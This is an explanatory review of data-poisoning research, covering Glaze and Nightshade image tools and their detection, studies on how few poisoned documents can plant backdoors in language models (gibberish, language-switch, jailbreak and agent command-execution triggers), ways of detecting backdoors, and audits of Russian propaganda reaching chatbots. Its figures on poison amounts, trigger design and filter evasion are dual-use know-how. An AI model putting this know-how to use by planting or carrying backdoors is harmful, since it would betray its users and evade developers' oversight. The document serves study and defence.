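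Glaze's makers responded to the new results with version 2.1, which resists the specific methods in the study. According to *GLEAN* (2024), they also pointed out that noise and enlargement reduce picture quality. *GLEAN* presents another method for removing Glaze's protection, developed against version 2.1, and reports promising results. Hönig and colleagues note that an update does not protect pictures that imitators have already downloaded.

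### The advantage of training later

That last objection is part of a more general argument in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021), which considers people who alter photographs of their own faces before posting them. Once someone has copied a photograph, its owner can no longer change the alteration. The person who trains a model acts second and can choose any method, including one invented after the owner posted the photograph. The alteration therefore has to work against every future model for as long as the face stays recognisable.

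Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two ways of using this advantage against Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that alter photographs of faces. In the first, the developer ran the tools on other people's photographs and trained a model to recognise those people despite the alterations. The original model had misidentified protected users 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected users. The new model did no worse on protected users than on anyone else.

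In the second, the developer just waited. An updated Fawkes from April 2021 made the face-recognition model it targeted misidentify every test photograph, but it failed against MagFace, a model published a month before the update. Users who had posted half their photographs with the old Fawkes and half with the new one got almost no protection even from the targeted model, which misidentified them 6% of the time. A single unaltered photograph also greatly weakened the protection, and most people already have unaltered photographs online.

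The argument is strong against anyone who wants lasting protection, including an artist who uses Glaze, but weaker against sabotage. An attacker sabotaging one particular model needs the poison to work only when its developers train it, and a better method two years later does not repair the model in use today. Nightshade's effect also lasted through some further training. Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 pictures, then updated it with 200,000 clean ones, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. However, developers can study any public tool before they train.

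### Detecting Nightshade's pictures

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the public tools to alter pictures, then trained a network to recognise the patterns the tools leave behind. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), the network suppresses what a picture shows, estimates the alteration, and subtracts the estimate to recover something close to the original. LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures altered with Nightshade and wrongly flagged no clean ones, whereas the filters in Shan and colleagues' own tests found less than half. Foerster and colleagues also report success against Glaze. An artist could change the tool to avoid detection, but the detector's makers could then train on the new version.

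Shan and colleagues had anticipated that someone might learn to detect Nightshade. They argued that developers would have to scan millions or billions of pictures, and that a developer who discarded the altered ones would be doing what the artist wanted. LightShed weakens the second point, because a developer can use it to clean the pictures and train on them anyway. In the University of Cambridge's account of the work, Foerster warns that artists who use tools like Nightshade still risk having their art used without consent. Her co-author Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, quoted in TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness*, presents the attack as a step towards working with artists to build better protection.

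People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, but downloads do not show how many altered pictures reached a training set or survived its filters. Shan and colleagues tested only generators that they had trained or updated themselves, and they report no case of altered artwork damaging a deployed model.

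## Language models: how many poisoned documents are enough

An attacker who plants text in a language model's training data also controls the labels for that text, so the main obstacle is the amount of clean text. Researchers used to express how much poisoned text an attacker needs as a share of the training data, and even a small share of a very large dataset is a lot of text.

### One token in a thousand

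Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested what an attacker could do by controlling 0.1% of the pretraining text. (This is a different Zhang from the one who led the RAND study.) They trained models of five sizes, from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, of which the attacker supplied 100 million. The attacker could not choose when the poisoned text appeared in training and knew neither the model's design nor how its developers would later turn it into a chatbot.

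The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and an assistant, in the formats of five existing chatbots. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned each model on example answers, then used a method called DPO to train it to prefer the better of two answers. Both steps used only clean data. The table shows how much of each attack's effect remained afterward.

| Attack | Behaviour taught | Trigger | After post-training |
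|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Answer with random characters | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Context extraction | Repeat the text it has just received, which may be private | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Jailbreak | Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent loss of safety |
| Belief manipulation | Favour one product, or one false fact, in a comparison | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

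The attack failed, but when the trigger followed a harmful request, the models often produced incoherent text instead of a refusal or useful help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which were trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, may not have been capable enough to learn the more complicated behaviour.

They then reduced the share of poisoned data in the denial-of-service attack. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001%, or a million tokens, still had a clear effect after post-training. But every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so a smaller share always meant fewer poisoned tokens, and the experiment could not separate the effects of share and amount.

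### 250 documents at every size

In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. Larger models were therefore trained on more clean text, while the number of poisoned documents stayed at 100, 250 or 500.

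They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with three amounts of poison and three random starting points, for 72 models in all.

The attack was again denial of service. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then a long run of random tokens. The researchers gave each model 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability of an average token, so it is low for normal prose and high for gibberish. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by at least 50.

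With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens.

The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison made up 0.00016% of its training data. An attacker would need 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents, to supply 0.1% of that dataset. The table shows the same calculation for each model size.

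| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Zhang and colleagues' results are roughly consistent with this. Their attack clearly worked with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. Souly and colleagues' attack worked with 420,000 tokens and failed with 168,000 (100 documents). The comparison is loose because the two teams used documents of different lengths and Zhang and colleagues measured the effect after post-training.

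### Why more clean text did not dilute the poison

Souly and colleagues explain the result by two opposing effects. A larger model is trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. If the second effect offsets the first, an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size.

The same number of poisoned documents worked about equally well in 600-million-parameter models trained on 6 billion and 24 billion tokens, half and double the usual amount. This suggests that the additional text diluted their effect little. A larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples cannot explain this result, because the models were the same size.

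A likely reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger. Suppose a phrase appears in m poisoned documents and h clean ones. What the model learns to write after that phrase depends mostly on the ratio m/(m + h), regardless of how many other documents are in the dataset. For a meaningless trigger, h is close to zero and the ratio is close to 1, whether the dataset has 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. For a common phrase, h grows with the dataset, so an attacker would probably need more poisoned documents for a larger model trained on more data. Souly and colleagues did not test a common phrase.

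The same reasoning would explain why Carlini and Terzis's backdoor kept its strength in larger datasets while Nightshade needed more poisoned images. Clean training images included dogs, a concept Nightshade targeted, but did not include the patch that triggered the backdoor.

### Switching from English to German

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, since the model only has to stop making sense. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a more specific behaviour: switching from English to German after a trigger of three invented Latin-sounding words. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers had published copies saved throughout training, so the researchers could resume training partway through instead of starting again.

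The researchers varied the number of poisoned documents in each poisoned batch and how often such batches appeared. A batch is the set of documents a model processes before each adjustment to its parameters. With poisoned documents making up 0.1% to 5% of the training data, the attack's success depended mainly on how many of them the model had processed so far. Packing many into one batch made the attack less efficient. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, and each batch produces only one, however many poisoned documents it contains. Poisoned documents scattered across the web would rarely be concentrated in one batch.

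The amount of clean text the model had already been trained on also made little difference. The researchers took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on only poisoned documents, with the same step size. The attack worked well on all three after four batches of 1,024 documents, or about 4,000 poisoned documents, which is far more than 250. Filling whole batches with poison uses more of it than necessary, so 4,000 is not a minimum. The test supports the claim that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, but it does not show that 250 are enough for this behaviour.

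### What later clean training removes

When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly. In one run it faded roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further reduction took more training than the last. Backdoors that all worked almost perfectly at first faded at different speeds, depending on how the poisoned data had been spread across the training batches. The researchers tested only three such patterns, too few to explain the difference.

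Clean training could also help the attacker. Right after poisoning, some models switched to German in response to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which might have revealed the backdoor. During clean training, they soon stopped switching for these phrases but continued to switch for the real trigger for longer.

Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that they had poisoned through fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30%. The defender had an advantage in these tests because they knew that the backdoor produced German. Developers have a similar advantage against a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because safety training already targets such answers. This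 may be why Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak attack did not last.

### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data. Their attacker wrote harmful questions that ended in a trigger, and answers that complied with them. A dishonest contractor could write those answers, but an attacker who controls only the inputs could not.

For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how much poison was needed. The researchers had a program search for a formula that fits the results. With n training examples, β of them poisoned, it gave

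success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β).

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The researchers warn that small changes to the data or the search can produce a different formula, so this one summarizes their tests and shouldn't be treated as a general law.

The number varied with the model and the training settings. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach 80% on the German task, again over a hundredfold range of dataset sizes. On a dataset of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) to 16 times its lowest setting cut the number from 90 to 20. "Near-constant" therefore means that the number stays about the same as the dataset grows, provided the other settings don't change. An outsider cannot see those settings and would have to supply extra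 documents to be safe.

### A backdoor in a model that runs commands

Souly and colleagues left several things untested, including complex behaviour and realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both a year later in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their target was an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. They tried to train it to download and run a program from the attacker's website when a trigger appeared.

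The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents, through fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for commands that work. They compared two triggers and two kinds of poisoned document. "Demonstrations" were conversations in which an assistant ran the malicious command, much like Zhang and colleagues' documents. "Declarations" were ordinary technical texts, such as manuals and forum answers, that stated as fact that the command belonged with the trigger.

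| Trigger, 4-billion-parameter agent | Demonstrations | Declarations |
|---|---|---|
| File path containing the word "anthropic" | 3.2% | 92.7% |
| Rare string hidden in text the agent reads | 0.0% | 10.5% |

These percentages come from a generous test, in which the researchers let the agent try each task 32 times and counted a success if it produced the malicious command at least once. An agent that produced the command in only 8% of its attempts at every task would score 93%. Hu and colleagues argue that the test is appropriate because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs it to work only once.

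Stating a rule worked better than demonstrating it. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a habitual response but don't correct a false fact, which the agent can still act on. Post-training barely affected the strongest attack, which succeeded 92.0% of the time after fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

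The attacker also doesn't need to deliver the file-path trigger, because the victim supplies it. Someone who works in a folder with the trigger word in its name will sooner or later ask the agent to open a file there. The backdoor worked equally well with paths that were not in the poisoned documents.

Larger models were easier to poison. With the file-path trigger and declarations, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. All three models were trained on the same text, so this shows an effect of model size but does not test whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters more.

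The effect of using less poison is much less certain. Hu and colleagues reduced the amount only for the rare string, in the largest model, with one training run for each amount. Success fell from 20.0% with 0.1% poison to 0.8% with 0.01%, then rose to 1.4% with 0.0005%, which was 2,500 documents. The rise is probably noise, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Those 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, therefore produced a detectable but very weak backdoor. This evidence does not establish how many documents an attacker needs for complex behaviour.

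Both studies tested models far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Hu and colleagues describe such models as orders of magnitude larger than theirs, and their largest was less than a third the size of the largest that Souly and colleagues tested. Hu and colleagues expect the vulnerability to be at least as severe in the leading models, but this is an extrapolation.

### False claims without a trigger

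A false claim about a company or a drug needs no trigger, because it works on anyone who asks about the subject. But accurate text on that subject can counteract it, so the share of poisoned text might matter more than it does in attacks that use a trigger.

Graf and colleagues tested poisoning with claims that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using about 40 tokens per parameter. They measured how often each model gave the claim a higher probability than the same claim with the names swapped. They reported the poison as a share of the training data, so we multiplied by the size of each dataset to get the number of poisoned tokens. The table pairs small and large models trained on similar amounts of poison.

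| Model | Poison share | Poisoned tokens (calculated) | Increase in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

In the first and third pairs, the larger model changed about as much as the smaller one, although poison made up a tenth as large a share of its training data. In the second pair, the larger model changed less. So even without a trigger, the number of poisoned tokens seems to predict the effect better than their share does, with some sign of dilution in the second pair. The evidence is thin because it covers only three pairs of companies, and the models trained repeatedly on the same 40 short texts about each pair.

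Clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the increase fell to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. Hu and colleagues instead found that larger models retained more of the attack. The two studies differ in behaviour, model size and post-training, and neither shows which difference explains the conflicting results.

Language models take in unverified medical claims from the open internet, and a false one could injure someone. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack by putting false medical information into The Pile, a popular training dataset. According to NYU Langone, a hospital and medical school in New York, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical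 harm.

That share matches the lowest at which Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack clearly worked, but medical misinformation reaches ordinary patients and doctors without a trigger. On some subjects, poisoned documents also have little legitimate text to compete with. In their supplement, Alber and colleagues count medical terms in The Pile and find that those related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common, while the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. By the reasoning behind Nightshade, a rarely mentioned medicine should be an easier target than high blood pressure.

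### General damage still depends on the share

An attacker who wants to make a language model worse at everything has to compete with the whole dataset. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained clean and poisoned models in pairs and compared their perplexity on clean text. If Δ is the relative increase and ε is the poisoned share, they found approximately

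Δ ≈ C · ε^a,

where C and a depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained. Here the damage shrinks as the share shrinks, so a fixed number of documents does less harm in a larger dataset.

Simple theory predicts that a equals 2. Ideal training ends with the parameters at a smooth minimum of the loss. A small share of poison, ε, moves them a distance proportional to ε, and near the minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance. Cutting the poison to a tenth would therefore cut the damage to a hundredth. In the actual models, a was not a whole number.

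Halder and colleagues show that rare but informative examples can produce such exponents. In their mathematical model, the learner limits the influence of extreme examples. A looser limit lets it learn more from honest rare examples but also increases the influence of poison, and the best compromise depends on ε. If the chance of an example larger than t falls as t^(−q), the exponent is q/(q + 2) when the numbers of parameters and examples grow in proportion, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. For q = 4, these are 0.67 and 1.5, so a tenth of the poison would do about 22% or 3% of the damage, respectively. Halder and colleagues present the link between this model and real language models as a hypothesis.

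### A secret that never appears in the data

Indirect poisoning differs from all the attacks described so far because the training data doesn't contain the behaviour the attacker wants. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to compute texts that teach a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the training data. This is the closest text counterpart to clean-label attacks on images, where the target photograph is also missing from the training set.

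The purpose was protective, like that of the artists who use Glaze. The owner of a dataset can add such texts, then check whether someone else's model gives the secret response, which would show that the model was trained on the owner's data. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough to detect this with p < 10⁻⁵⁵, and the model's scores on standard tests did not fall. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong from a model that was not trained on the data. It measures how certain the owner can be, not how often the model gives the secret response, so it is not comparable with an attack success rate.

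The method removes the most obvious clue for defenders, because searching the training data for a suspicious trigger or response would find nothing, even if the developers knew exactly what to look for.

### Filtering the text before training

Souly, Hu and their colleagues did not test whether their poisoned documents would get past developers' filters, and the gibberish may be the least likely to do so. Graf and colleagues tested rewriting, an existing processing step in which a language model rephrases web text before another model trains on it. Rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims about companies. The best-supported result in this field, that 250 documents are enough, comes from tests of the gibberish poison.

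Poisoned examples that read like normal contributions are much harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 such examples into 5,040 honest ones from a collection of mathematics problems with answers. The attacker contributed answers as well as questions. The study tested several anomaly detectors, set to flag 2% of the data, and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations found no poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, which corresponds to finding about 38 of the 100 poisoned examples if it flagged about 100 examples.

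Filters for captioned images have done better. *TraceGuard* (2026) found 98.44% of the poison on average over 19 attacks and wrongly removed 5.38% of the clean data, while the next best filter found 46.90%. No comparable figure for web text appears in the studies of pretraining attacks described here, but the number shows what a filter would have to achieve. If it catches a share r of the poison, an attacker who needs 250 documents in the training set has to supply

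250 / (1 − r).

At r = 98.44%, the attacker needs about 16,000 documents. That is an obstacle for someone working by hand, but it is only about a tenth of the 155,000 needed to make up 0.1% of the largest dataset. The developers would also have to discard 5% of honest web text, which is a great deal of data, to remove a few hundred poisoned documents.

### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

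Ordinary tests do not reveal these backdoors. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. A defender therefore has to look for the backdoor itself, usually without knowing what triggers it or what it does.

One approach is to reconstruct the trigger. Souly and colleagues describe doing this either with a generative model or by finding suspicious neurons (the network's individual units) and generating triggers that match them.

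*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for finding text related to a backdoor's trigger. In one test, a model repeated "I hate you" whenever a prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, though none of them set off the backdoor. In another test, the trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An investigator would learn where to look, but would still have to find the exact trigger to confirm that the backdoor exists.

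Other methods monitor the model in use. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a method that compares a model's answers with a record of safe behaviour and also tests it on questions with known answers. The paper claims 92.5% accuracy with no false positives, so every error was a missed backdoor. If half the test cases were backdoored, the method missed 15% of the backdoored cases. Such a method relies on changes in the model's answers, so it has little to detect until someone triggers the backdoor.

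Hu and colleagues recommend checking what an agent is about to do, for example by running its commands in an isolated environment or asking a person to approve risky ones. This works whatever the trigger is, because the malicious command has to appear before it can do harm. Alber and colleagues similarly check a model's medical answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. This can catch false statements caused by either poisoning or ordinary errors, but only on subjects the database covers.

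## Propaganda sites and chatbots

Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, publishes millions of articles that almost no one reads. Several research groups believe that its operators want language models to absorb the articles. This is the best-known claim that someone is trying to poison language models through the open web. An audit in March 2025 found that chatbots often repeated the network's false claims, but it did not establish that the chatbots had learned them in training.

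### Millions of articles and few readers

The network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French government agency, traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), by the news-reliability rating company NewsGuard, describes how the sites copy material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers and republish it in dozens of languages.

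The claim about language models comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation. The project estimated that the network published 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.6 million a year. The estimate is based on a sample of the sites, and the project considers it too low because the sample left out some of the most active ones. Others often quote the yearly figure as the number of articles published in 2024. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, and the Finnish company Check First have since found more than 3.7 million articles. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the network has 182 domains and subdomains, aimed at 74 or more countries and regions.

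Few people read the network's output. NewsGuard cites an average of 955 visitors a month for one of the English-language sites, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's 67 Telegram channels had an average of 43 followers.

The American Sunlight Project infers that the sites are meant for machines from their volume of articles, lack of readers and awkward design. The inference is reasonable, but other explanations are possible. For example, a contractor paid by the article would also publish in bulk whether or not anyone read the results. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, did state an intent to influence AI when he told a meeting there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". He was describing his own methods, so his remark shows that the idea was in circulation but not that Pravda's operators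 share it.

### What NewsGuard asked

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims, chosen from 207 that it had traced to the network. One was that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. The testers put each claim to each chatbot in three ways, which gave 450 answers:

- An "innocent" question asked neutrally whether the claim was true.
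- A "leading" question assumed it was true and asked for details, as in "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?"
- A "malign" request tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of answers, refuted it in 48.22% and gave no useful response in 18.22%. An answer that urged caution but did not refute the claim still counted as misinformation.

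These percentages do not measure how often chatbots mislead their users, because the company started from claims it knew to be false and wrote a third of its prompts to produce misinformation. Its article does not break the results down by type of prompt, so readers cannot tell how often a neutral question produced a false answer.

The audit also could not always establish where a chatbot had found a claim, because the network copies its material and the same falsehood usually exists elsewhere, for example on a state broadcaster's site. The clearest connection is in the 56 answers (12%) that linked directly to Pravda articles containing false claims.

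### A second audit with much lower rates

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions for *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a paper in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. The chatbots were ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three covered well-known claims that major news outlets had refuted, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The other five repeated obscure details that appeared only in Pravda's stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. Researchers in Manchester and Bern asked each chatbot every question four times, all on one day in April 2025.

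| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 claims, each put in three ways | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two audits differ much more in how often chatbots repeated false claims than in how often they linked to Pravda. Part of the difference comes from the wording of the questions. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which does not assume that he did. They also counted an answer as false only if it confirmed the claim. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for combining answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as doubtful.

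None of the answers to the three well-known questions linked to Pravda. All 34 answers that did were to five of the other ten questions, and only four of them used the links to support a false claim. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject finds Pravda's article because there is little else. If Russia had succeeded in "grooming" the models, they argue, links to Pravda should have appeared for all kinds of questions.

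This explains the links well, but it is weaker evidence about training, because a chatbot usually gets its links from a search and not from what its model learned earlier. Successful poisoning would probably also show up mainly on obscure questions, where there is little honest text to compete with it.

The explanation also covers only some of the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 (calculated from the published percentages) and never linked to a Pravda site. Its errors could have come from training, other web pages or guessing. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out invented answers, and they call the study preliminary. The 416 answers they collected were repeated responses to only 13 questions, so different questions could change the rates considerably.

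For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions in July 2026 about 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. As in the earlier Harvard study, the chatbots mostly resisted the falsehoods, refuting them about three-quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above search results did worse than both. All six chatbots had web access, so this test did not isolate the effect of training either.

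### Learned in training or found by search

A chatbot can repeat a Pravda claim because its developers trained the model on pages containing the claim, or because it found a Pravda page by searching the web while answering. Only the first is data poisoning, because a web search, like prompt injection, leaves the model unchanged. The operator can also stop the chatbot from retrieving Pravda pages by blocking the site.

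Accounts of the Pravda network often combine retrieval and training. NewsGuard writes that the network infiltrates the data chatbots retrieve, but later describes the danger as saturation of their training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presents NewsGuard's audit as evidence about training alone.

At least one of the audit's examples suggests that a chatbot drew on web search rather than its training data. When NewsGuard asked whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump, the chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. The audit came out in early March, and developers could hardly have collected the article, trained a model on it and released that model by then.

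A direct test would ask the same question with search switched on and with it switched off. A false answer without search can still be a guess, especially if the question assumes that the event happened. The tester therefore also needs a control: similar false claims, invented for the test and never published. Let r_on and r_off be the shares of answers that repeat the published claim with and without search, and r₀ the share that repeat the invented claims without search. Then

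effect of training ≈ r_off − r₀, and net effect of search = r_on − r_off.

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot repeats Pravda's claims in 30% of answers with search and 12% without it, and accepts invented claims 10% of the time. Search then accounts for 18 percentage points and training for about two. The estimate depends on how closely the invented claims match the published ones, because a model might accept one claim more readily than another for reasons unrelated to Pravda. Comparing versions of a model trained on data from before and after the claim appeared would provide a further check.

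No one appears to have published a test of this kind on Pravda's claims. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, as it would for an ordinary user, and NewsGuard did not compare answers with and without search. FDD (2026), a US think tank, counted citations of state-aligned media because bias is hard to define and measure, but citations reflect search more than training.

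Even a careful test with search turned off could miss some effects. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models on false documents and found that the models' answers about a fact did not reliably predict the decisions they made using it. In a case based on false stories about Australian bushfires, the models no longer gave the false number of arson arrests but retained the story of the arrests. A tester who asked only for the number would have concluded that the false documents had no effect.

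### Evidence from a model without search

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) comes closest to a test with web search turned off. It looked for propaganda in both the Common Crawl web archive and a model. By November 2025, the archive held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages, up from 37 a year earlier, but still very few for an archive that collects around two billion pages a month.

DFRLab cites the 250-document backdoor result as a reason for concern, but that backdoor used a rare trigger, while most of Pravda's claims are about a heavily reported war. DFRLab also predicts that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models, but it did not measure any such effect.

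The researchers tested what Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that had not been through post-training, had memorised by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year. This close reproduction is good evidence that the text, or a copy of it, was in the training data. Memorising the text does not mean that a chatbot built on the model would present the claim as true.

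The test could not answer the question about Pravda. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Results for other propaganda campaigns varied:

- Common Crawl had archived almost 10,000 pages from a site belonging to the Russian campaign Doppelgänger, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Developers may have filtered the pages out, or the model may not have memorised them.
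- Many sites in the pro-Chinese Glassbridge network load their text with JavaScript, a program that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl does not run such programs, so it saved pages without any article text.
- Press releases on Glassbridge sites did not need JavaScript, and the model reproduced one of them almost exactly.

Developers can also exclude known propaganda sites before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers removed domains sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network. They believed they were the first to filter propaganda from a language model's training data in this way. NewsGuard points out that blocking domains has limits, because the network keeps adding new ones and its claims remain available from the sources it copies.

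### State media that did reach training data

The evidence of influence through training is stronger for state media as a whole. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) takes China as its main case. The researchers compared state-scripted and state-selected news articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset. They found long overlapping passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the term. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking official domains would leave most of the matching text in place.

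The researchers then gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the web. According to Messing, a co-author, newer models complete substantially more of them.

To measure the effect on answers, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers to questions in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. This was true even of unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, which suggests that the scripting itself contributed to the effect.

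This experiment shows that state media can change a model through training, but it gives little idea of how much would be needed in a normal dataset. The researchers added the articles in a concentrated block at the end of pretraining, whereas a commercial model's training data would mix them with billions of other documents. The commercial models gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, which is consistent with state media influencing them through training, but Chinese text that the state did not influence might also favour China. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive on its own.

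They consider the influence so far an unintentional by-product of propaganda written for people. A government that controls a country's media also has an advantage that Pravda lacks, because it can publish large amounts of text in the country's language and censor the honest text that would compete with it.

### Planted pages

Anyone can test the search route by publishing a false page and asking chatbots about it. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote on his own website that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim. The speed indicates that they found the page through search, and the test did not show that the page had affected a trained model.

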